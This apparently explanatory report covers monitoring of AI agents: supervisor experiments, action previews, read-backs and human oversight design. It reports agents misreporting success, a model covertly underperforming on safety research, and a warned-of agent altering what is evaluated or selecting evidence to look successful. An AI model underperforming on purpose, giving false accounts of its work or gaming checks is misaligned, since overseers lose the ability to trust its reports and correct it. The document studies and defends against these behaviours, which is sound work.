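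Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.5% of the faulty synthetic records as unsafe, but also flagged about 24% of the sound ones. It had more trouble finding the error. For mistakes about the state of the task, which include false success reports, it found roughly the right step and named the right kind of error 47.4% of the time, and missed 31.4% entirely. GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% correctly and missed 42.7%.

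The models did worse when the record stopped just after the first error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 40.3% of these faulty records, and GPT-5.5 flagged the most, at 45.0%. A complete record can show later consequences and further errors that make the problem easier to recognize, but a monitor that has to intervene before the damage is done doesn't have that evidence.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested intervention directly, using small models that acted as customer-service and warehouse workers for a simulated online retailer. The models issued refunds, sent emails and corrected stock records. The researchers selected 62 runs that had failed in ways the models tended to repeat. They excluded runs that ended in a technical fault or reached the step limit, so in all 62 the model had marked the task as finished.

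In one 44-step run, the tools returned "ok" for the final refunds and for an email to the customer, and the worker closed the ticket. The task had failed because the email did not meet the requirements. The mail tool's "ok" accurately confirmed that it had accepted the message, but did not indicate whether the message was right.

To score a correction, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before a chosen step, substituted a new action and let the worker continue. They did this five times with the new action and five times with the worker's original action as a control. The score is the difference between the two success rates. In the email case, nine of the 13 models they tested proposed a better email, and the worker then succeeded in four or five of the five reruns. It succeeded in one of five with its original email, so these corrections scored 60 or 80 points.

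Five models also acted as live supervisors. Each saw the run so far and every irreversible action before it took effect, and could replace one action per run. The supervisors did not know which runs would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were on course to succeed.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs when supervising live | Gain on the same runs when diagnosing afterwards | Interventions in the 25 good runs |
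|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 47.1 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | Not tested | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 32.3 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 37.1 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 45.2 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in few of the good ones, but they lost points by choosing the wrong moment or the wrong action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining a failure afterwards but had the smallest gain when supervising live, and the gap between its two scores was statistically significant. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant gap.

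GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and have the worker look something up, but the worker still made the later decision and could repeat the mistake. With hindsight, the model usually placed its correction closer to the mistake. Canale and Soulis allowed only one replacement action per run, and a supervisor that could also stop the work or call a person might do better. A company that picks a monitor for how well it explains past failures could still end up with a poor one.

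### Do newer models do better?

Newer versions often, but not always, did better in the same test. Zhang and colleagues found that after a failed action, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted on a mistaken view of the situation in 26.9% of cases, compared with 46.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about half that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3.3 did no better than Llama 3.1. All of these models are now old. In the simulated houses, Qwen3.6-27B made 165 false reports of success, down from 219 for Qwen3.5-27B, but it failed to report 72 completed tasks, up from 45.

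Those experiments did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so their rates are not estimates for the current leading models. Canale and Soulis tested recent models, but as judges of another agent's work. Among the 13 models that diagnosed failures afterwards, Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points, GPT-6 Astra came eighth with 42.9, and Claude Fable 5.1 came twelfth with 36.1. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its effort. The safest conclusion is that a company's flagship model is not necessarily its best monitor.

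Better perception and memory would reduce false reports that come from an agent's wrong estimate of its work, but would not necessarily reduce the others. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An agent's report can therefore mislead even when the agent estimates its work correctly.

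## Design lessons for previews generated by AI systems

A *preview*, unlike a status report, shows an action's predicted result before the agent acts, so that a person or the agent can decide whether to go ahead. The system starts from its estimate of the present state and uses a *world model*, the part of the system that represents the situation and predicts the effects of actions, to calculate what should happen next. A preview such as "400 files deleted, 60 GB freed" can therefore be wrong because of an error in either the estimate or the calculation. It can also leave out something that matters.

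### Three ways a preview can be wrong

Let x stand for the features of the world that the model represents, such as the names, sizes and dates of files, and let z stand for everything else. The system has only an estimate of x, written x̂. For an action a, the world model W produces

preview = W(x̂, a)

The real result depends on the actual x, on z and on the action.

A *starting-state error* occurs when the estimate x̂ differs from the actual state x, for example because a list of files is out of date. The model may then calculate correctly from a situation that no longer exists. A *prediction error* occurs when the estimate is right but the model predicts the wrong effect, for example because it treats every delete command as successful. An *omission error* occurs when the action affects something in z, such as a program that needs one of the files.

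If a feature missing from the model affects something the model does represent, the result will differ from the preview, and a later observation can reveal the error. But an action can also damage only the missing feature. The result then matches the preview exactly, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

Such an omission leaves no mark on the preview because z does not appear in the formula. If two folders hold identical files but a payroll program needs a file in only one of them, the model receives the same input for both and produces the same preview. The preview is then no better as evidence than the command light in the valve example. If programs depend on 2% of old files, the chance that a program needs a given old file is still 2% after someone has studied a flawless preview. Sharper graphics or a confidence score calculated from the same inputs would not change that figure.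 The preview helps only if the model represents a feature that hints at the dependency, such as a file name containing "payroll".

Realistic pictures make it easy to forget that a preview may not match the actual state of the world. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a generated scene can look coherent even though the model has no lasting record of objects outside the view. Google DeepMind reported a visual memory of about one minute when it announced Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can move through.

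### Accurate simulations that did not help

Even a correct preview may not improve a decision. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that could either act or first simulate an action. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes onto targets, finding a location and handling objects with a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, so its predictions had none of the three errors.

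Six of the nine models' average success rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points when they had the simulator. One model showed no change, GPT-5-mini gained 2 points and GPT-5 gained 1. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in only about a fifth of tasks but improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. When the researchers made simulation compulsory, average performance fell on every task.

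Qian and colleagues blame how the agents used the simulations. Some agents kept planning without making progress, and others misread the predicted outcome. That is probably part of the explanation, but each simulation in the published procedure also used one of the agent's limited turns, so agents that simulated often had fewer left for real moves. This would hurt most when simulation was compulsory. The study did not test Claude or Gemini, and the models it did test are well behind those of late 2026. It shows that accurate foresight does not automatically help an agent, but it does not establish how much current agents would gain from it.

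In a separate set of tests, agents answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the world model. An agent could guess an answer, request a simulation of that guess, and become more confident in a wrong answer because the result looked plausible. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing each with what the agent can observe.

A preview of a single plan shows the plan working. It would be more informative if it also showed what the person should expect to see if the plan's main assumption were false. Simulating that case takes extra time, though, and gives the person more to read.

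### Labels, ages and unknown values

A preview should label each item as commanded, sensed, estimated or predicted, and show how old the information is. Without labels, users could mistake a file count that software calculated from its own delete commands for one reported by the server, which would repeat the confusion at Three Mile Island.

Control-room guidance already covers much of this. The guidelines described here come from Revision 3 of the NRC's review guidelines (2020). The current edition is Revision 4, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues' *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2026). It made minor changes to the section on displays and added a section on how a control room's displays and controls work together.

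*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, which the NRC published in December 2025, presents the research behind the section on faulty displays in the NRC's guidelines. Under the guidelines, operators should be able to tell whether a user entered a value, a sensor measured it directly, software derived it from other sensors, or software computed it as a higher-level summary. The last two are estimates, but the list has no category for predictions, so a preview needs one more label. The NRC also wants displays to show the time of the data when operators need to judge how current it is.

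Similarly, US federal regulations require an airliner's automatic flight controls to indicate their current mode. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, presumably because it shows what the pilot selected rather than what the system is doing.

A preview should label each calculated value with the age of its oldest input. If software works out "60 GB freed" this morning from yesterday's file list, the figure is a day old, even though the calculation is new. Labeling these values adds engineering work, because the software has to keep the source and time of every value through every calculation. It also adds clutter, and users are unlikely to read 400 separate labels. A designer can use one label for a group of items with the same source and time, and mark the exceptions.

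When the system has no reliable value, the preview should show "unknown" instead of a default. The NRC distinguishes *invalid* data, which have failed a check, from *unvalidated* data, which the software had no way to check. A preview should likewise distinguish a file server that returned an error from one the agent never contacted, instead of marking both with a single symbol like the question marks at Three Mile Island.

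Guidance differs on whether to keep showing doubtful data. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety library, recommends that new airliners detect and remove invalid attitude, airspeed and altitude data. The US transportation department's display guidance, DOT (2013), places failure flags where the information they replace would appear. The NRC would instead keep unvalidated data on the screen, clearly marked, because trained operators may still find it useful.

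The difference makes sense because a pilot may have seconds to react to a false airspeed, while a reactor operator often has longer. Most people who review an agent's plan also have some time, so their preview can show "unknown" beside the last confirmed value and its age. However, an agent that stops at every unknown value will get little done, and people who see too many unknowns will start to click past them. The label also works only for gaps the software can recognize, a limitation it also had on the DC-10.

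### Desired and observed state in software

Some widely used software already keeps the commanded state separate from the observed one. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, has a "spec" field for what the user wants and a "status" field for what the system has observed. If a user asks for five copies of a program and two crash, the spec still reads five while the status falls to three. A controller program compares the two and starts replacements.

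Many of these status records also include the version number of the request they describe, so a user who has just changed the request can tell whether the status describes the new version. If Kubernetes stops receiving reports from a server, it marks the server's readiness as "Unknown".

A drawback of keeping two records is that they will often disagree for harmless reasons while a change is under way. The observed state can also miss problems. For example, Kubernetes can correctly report that a program is running while the program produces wrong answers.

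Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers and networks, produces something closer to an AI preview. Users write files that describe the equipment they want. Terraform keeps its own record of the equipment it manages, and by default it checks that record against the cloud provider before it prints a plan of what it would add, change or delete. It marks values it can't determine in advance as "known after apply".

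All three preview errors can occur in a Terraform plan. A starting-state error can occur if users turn off the check with the cloud provider, or if they save a plan and run it later. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record has changed in the meantime, but a change made directly at the cloud provider doesn't alter that record. A prediction error occurs when the provider refuses a change that the plan listed as possible. And if an employee set up a server outside Terraform, the plan won't mention it, even if the server depends on a network that the plan would delete.

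### Reading back and comparing sources

After each step, the system should observe the world again (a *read-back*) and compare the result with the preview. Gemini CLI went on to move files without a read-back. In aviation, SKYbrary's *SE032* similarly recommends alerting the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's command.

A preview already contains the expected result, which makes it easier to compare that result with the actual one. The software should save the preview before the action starts so that the agent can't revise its expectations to fit the outcome. Zhu and Cai recommend fixing the objective, the environment's identity and the source of the measurements in advance wherever possible.

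Read-backs take time and add load to the systems they query. Some storage services return old data for a short time after a change, so an immediate read-back can cause a false alarm. A read-back also comes after the action, too late to prevent a mistake that can't be undone. Before deleting a large batch of files, the agent can delete one unimportant file and check the result.

The system should also raise an alert when two sources disagree. This check fails if one fault makes both sources wrong in the same way, as happened on the Royal Majesty. The NRC recommends *analytical redundancy*, which uses physical laws to check one measurement against others. For example, software can calculate the coolant flow in a reactor from the power and the rise in the coolant's temperature, then compare the result with the flow meter. An agent that deletes files could compare the number of files left with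 the amount of free disk space.

A second AI model is a weaker check than it may seem. Zhu and Cai warn that copies of a model with different role names can share training data, instructions, tools and sources, so they may make the same errors. If the reviewing model gets the same outdated file list as the agent, it will probably approve the agent's mistake. Giving it direct access to the file server would make its review more independent.

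Disagreement alerts also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps a day and two of them go wrong. An alert that catches 90% of the errors but also goes off on 1% of the correct steps will produce about 20 false alarms a day and fewer than two real alerts. Only about one alert in twelve would be real, so people might start to ignore them all.

### Testing the alert and choosing where to show it

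To avoid repeating Boeing's mistake with the disagree alert, developers of AI agents should test each alert from the fault to the user's screen, in the configuration that customers receive. For a file agent, they could make a test server return "ok" without deleting the file, then check whether a warning appears on the screen.

Testing the model alone would not be enough, because a change to another part of the system could also disable an alert. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a configured system made up of the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in and the person or institution that gives it authority. They cite a finding from research on SWE-agent, a coding agent, that the design of the commands and feedback could materially change how an agent performed.

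Five settings that a customer can turn on or off give 32 combinations, and each new model or set of instructions may require another round of tests. A company that can't test every combination can test the ones it sells most and those that remove a source the alert depends on. The NRC also recommends letting operators request a check of the displays and controls without disturbing the plant. Users of an agent could have a similar button that simulates a failed action.

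The result of a check should appear where the person makes the decision, which the acoustic monitor's reading at Davis-Besse did not. The NRC recommends placing information close together if people have to compare it. In a preview of a deletion, the age of the file list should appear beside the approval button rather than in a log that users have to open.

The check also has to come before any irreversible action. Zhu and Cai note that if the agent asks afterward, the person is only being notified and has no control. Space near the approval button is limited, and every extra warning makes the others easier to miss, so designers have to choose the few facts that could change the decision and put the rest on another screen.

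### An agent deletes old files

Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete from a shared folder every file that nobody has changed for two years. The agent has a 14-hour-old list of 1,200 files, 400 of which meet that condition. Its preview shows 400 deletions and 800 files remaining.

The first problem is a starting-state error. A colleague updated one of the 400 files that morning, so the agent should now keep it. If the preview shows the list's age beside the approval button, the employee can see that the list was made before the working day began and ask for a new one. The agent could also automatically refresh any list more than a few minutes old. The new preview shows 399 deletions and 801 files remaining.

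Someone could still change a file between the new list and the deletion. To guard against this, the agent can make each delete command conditional on the file's last-changed time still matching the list. The file server then compares the times at the moment of deletion.

The second problem is a prediction error. The server returns "ok" to a delete command but leaves the file in place because another program has it open. The world model treats "ok" as a successful deletion and predicts that 801 files remain. A read-back from the server shows 802, and tracing the mismatch leads to the file that was not deleted.

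The read-back has to come from the server. If the agent's software keeps a local copy of the list and removes an entry whenever it sends a delete command, that copy shows only the commanded state, so it will show 801 files and seem to confirm the preview even if some deletions failed.

The third problem is an omission error. A payroll program reads a file of tax rates on the last day of each month. Nobody has changed the file for years, so it qualifies for deletion, and the world model has no information about which programs read which files. The preview shows the file disappearing, the server deletes it, and the read-back confirms it is gone. Every comparison succeeds, but the payroll program fails at the end of the month.

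| Error | What exposes or limits it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague updated a file after the agent made its list | The age label and a fresh list | Someone changes another file just before the deletion |
| The server returns "ok" but keeps a file | A read-back from the server | The read-back uses a copy that shares the error |
| The payroll program needs a file | A record of which programs read the file, or a delay before permanent deletion | The program runs less often than the record or the delay covers |

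Checking sources outside the preview could catch the payroll problem before the deletion. The server may keep an access log showing that the payroll program read the file last month, or the payroll staff may recognize the file's name. If designers add a "last read by" column to the preview, the system can look up that information or mark it as unknown. But someone has to think of the column first, and there will always be other features that nobody has included.

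A reversible step helps even if nobody has realized that the payroll program needs one of the files. The agent can move the files to a holding folder for 35 days before it deletes them. The payroll program will then fail to find its file at the end of the month, when the staff can still restore the file.

The delay has to be longer than the time between uses of the files. A program that prepares annual tax forms could run eleven months later, after the files are gone. The holding folder also won't help if the payroll program uses an old tax rate without reporting an error and nobody checks the payslips. In the meantime, the company doesn't get its disk space back, and keeping the files longer may conflict with a duty to erase personal data. These drawbacks are easier to accept for 400 files than for millions.

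### How far the comparison with valves holds

The obvious objection to these lessons is that a sensor can measure a valve's position but not a future event, such as whether tomorrow's deletion will succeed. Labeling a preview "predicted" is honest, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

The system can reduce errors about the starting state by sensing the present state before it acts. A company that saves its previews can later count how often the predicted results occurred and show that record beside the next preview. This works for common actions such as moving files, but rare actions, which are often the ones people most want to preview, may have no useful record.

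Shorter previews help too. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step preview will be entirely correct only about 60% of the time. Reading back the actual state after each step lets the system base its next prediction on that state, so an error doesn't spread unnoticed to later steps. This doesn't make the original preview more reliable, so the person who approved it may need to see a new one if the plan changes.

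Engineers can describe what it means for a valve to be closed, but an agent's goal may be much harder to measure. Zhu and Cai give the example of making a document accurate, which no single automatic test can confirm. Software can check that a file exists, that its links work and that its totals add up, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the document is right. The lessons from valves apply well to the software checks but offer little help with that judgment.

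Zhu and Cai warn that an agent could alter the object under evaluation or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. None of the equipment in the industrial accidents described earlier did this, and a valve can't respond to the way people inspect it. The risk is a reason to keep the read-back and the saved preview out of the agent's control, for example by running the check from an account the agent cannot use.

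Software is easier to check than a reactor in some respects. Replacing a plant's monitors is expensive, while generating a new file list usually takes seconds. Developers can also copy a folder, deliberately break something in the copy and repeat the test many times. This advantage shrinks when the agent sends messages, spends money or operates machinery, because a copy of the software does not include the people and objects affected.

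### Where human oversight should sit

People can't check every step of a busy agent. Reviewing 2,000 steps a day at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They cite research showing that experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

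Mitchell and colleagues still want people involved while the agent works, because nobody can list all its possible actions and failures in advance. They recommend reserving approvals for consequential steps, having software check anything that doesn't need human judgment, and grouping related changes so that a person can review them together. A person could also write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. A company could plant known errors in the agent's output to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention.

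In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) shift more of the human work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, with dozens of messages an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but periodically reviewing overall patterns could miss a confidential manuscript sent to the wrong person. They propose that the leader first set out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask for help. Afterwards, the leader inspects what happened and revises the instructions.

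The two proposals overlap, since Baum and colleagues would still bring in a person when one of those conditions arises. They differ mainly in how much people must anticipate. The file example suggests that people can limit some harms without foreseeing them. A rule that the agent must hold files for 35 days before deleting them protects the payroll file even if whoever wrote the rule has never heard of the payroll program. Rules that keep actions reversible are therefore more useful than a longer list of specific dangers, although they don't help with actions that can't be reversed at all.

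The errors that affect previews can also make rules set in advance fail. Suppose the employee tells the agent to ask before deleting any file changed in the past two years. If the agent applies the rule to its 14-hour-old list, the colleague's updated file still looks old and the agent never asks. The rule works only if software checks it against the server's current information. Inspecting the results afterwards has the same weakness if it relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

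One objection to giving human reviewers more support is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions in a changing situation. That is a real difference, but some of their evidence that AI use weakens people's judgment comes from personal accounts and early research on essay writing. That evidence doesn't establish how quickly a full-time reviewer of agents would lose the necessary skills.

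Mitchell and colleagues expect better explanations and records to solve only part of the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and no interface will fully prevent fatigue over long sessions. They therefore also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human approval could make matters worse. If tired reviewers approve short, confident plans most readily, training a model on those approvals may teach it to produce such plans. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to score previews by whether their predictions came true rather than by how often people approved them.

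Moving people away from individual steps also raises the question of who answers for a mistake that nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agent's instructions owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They distinguish this duty from blame, which a good justification or excuse can rule out. On this view, an employee responsible for the shared folder would have to explain the loss of the payroll file but might not be to blame for it. The loss would be easier to explain if the company had kept the preview, the file list with its age, and the read-back.

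Baum and colleagues also set conditions for handing over this much work. People must be able to express their instructions as reasons, compare the agent's actions with them, and make corrections that reliably change what the agent does. They argue that if a high-risk system can't meet those conditions, its owners should postpone using it.
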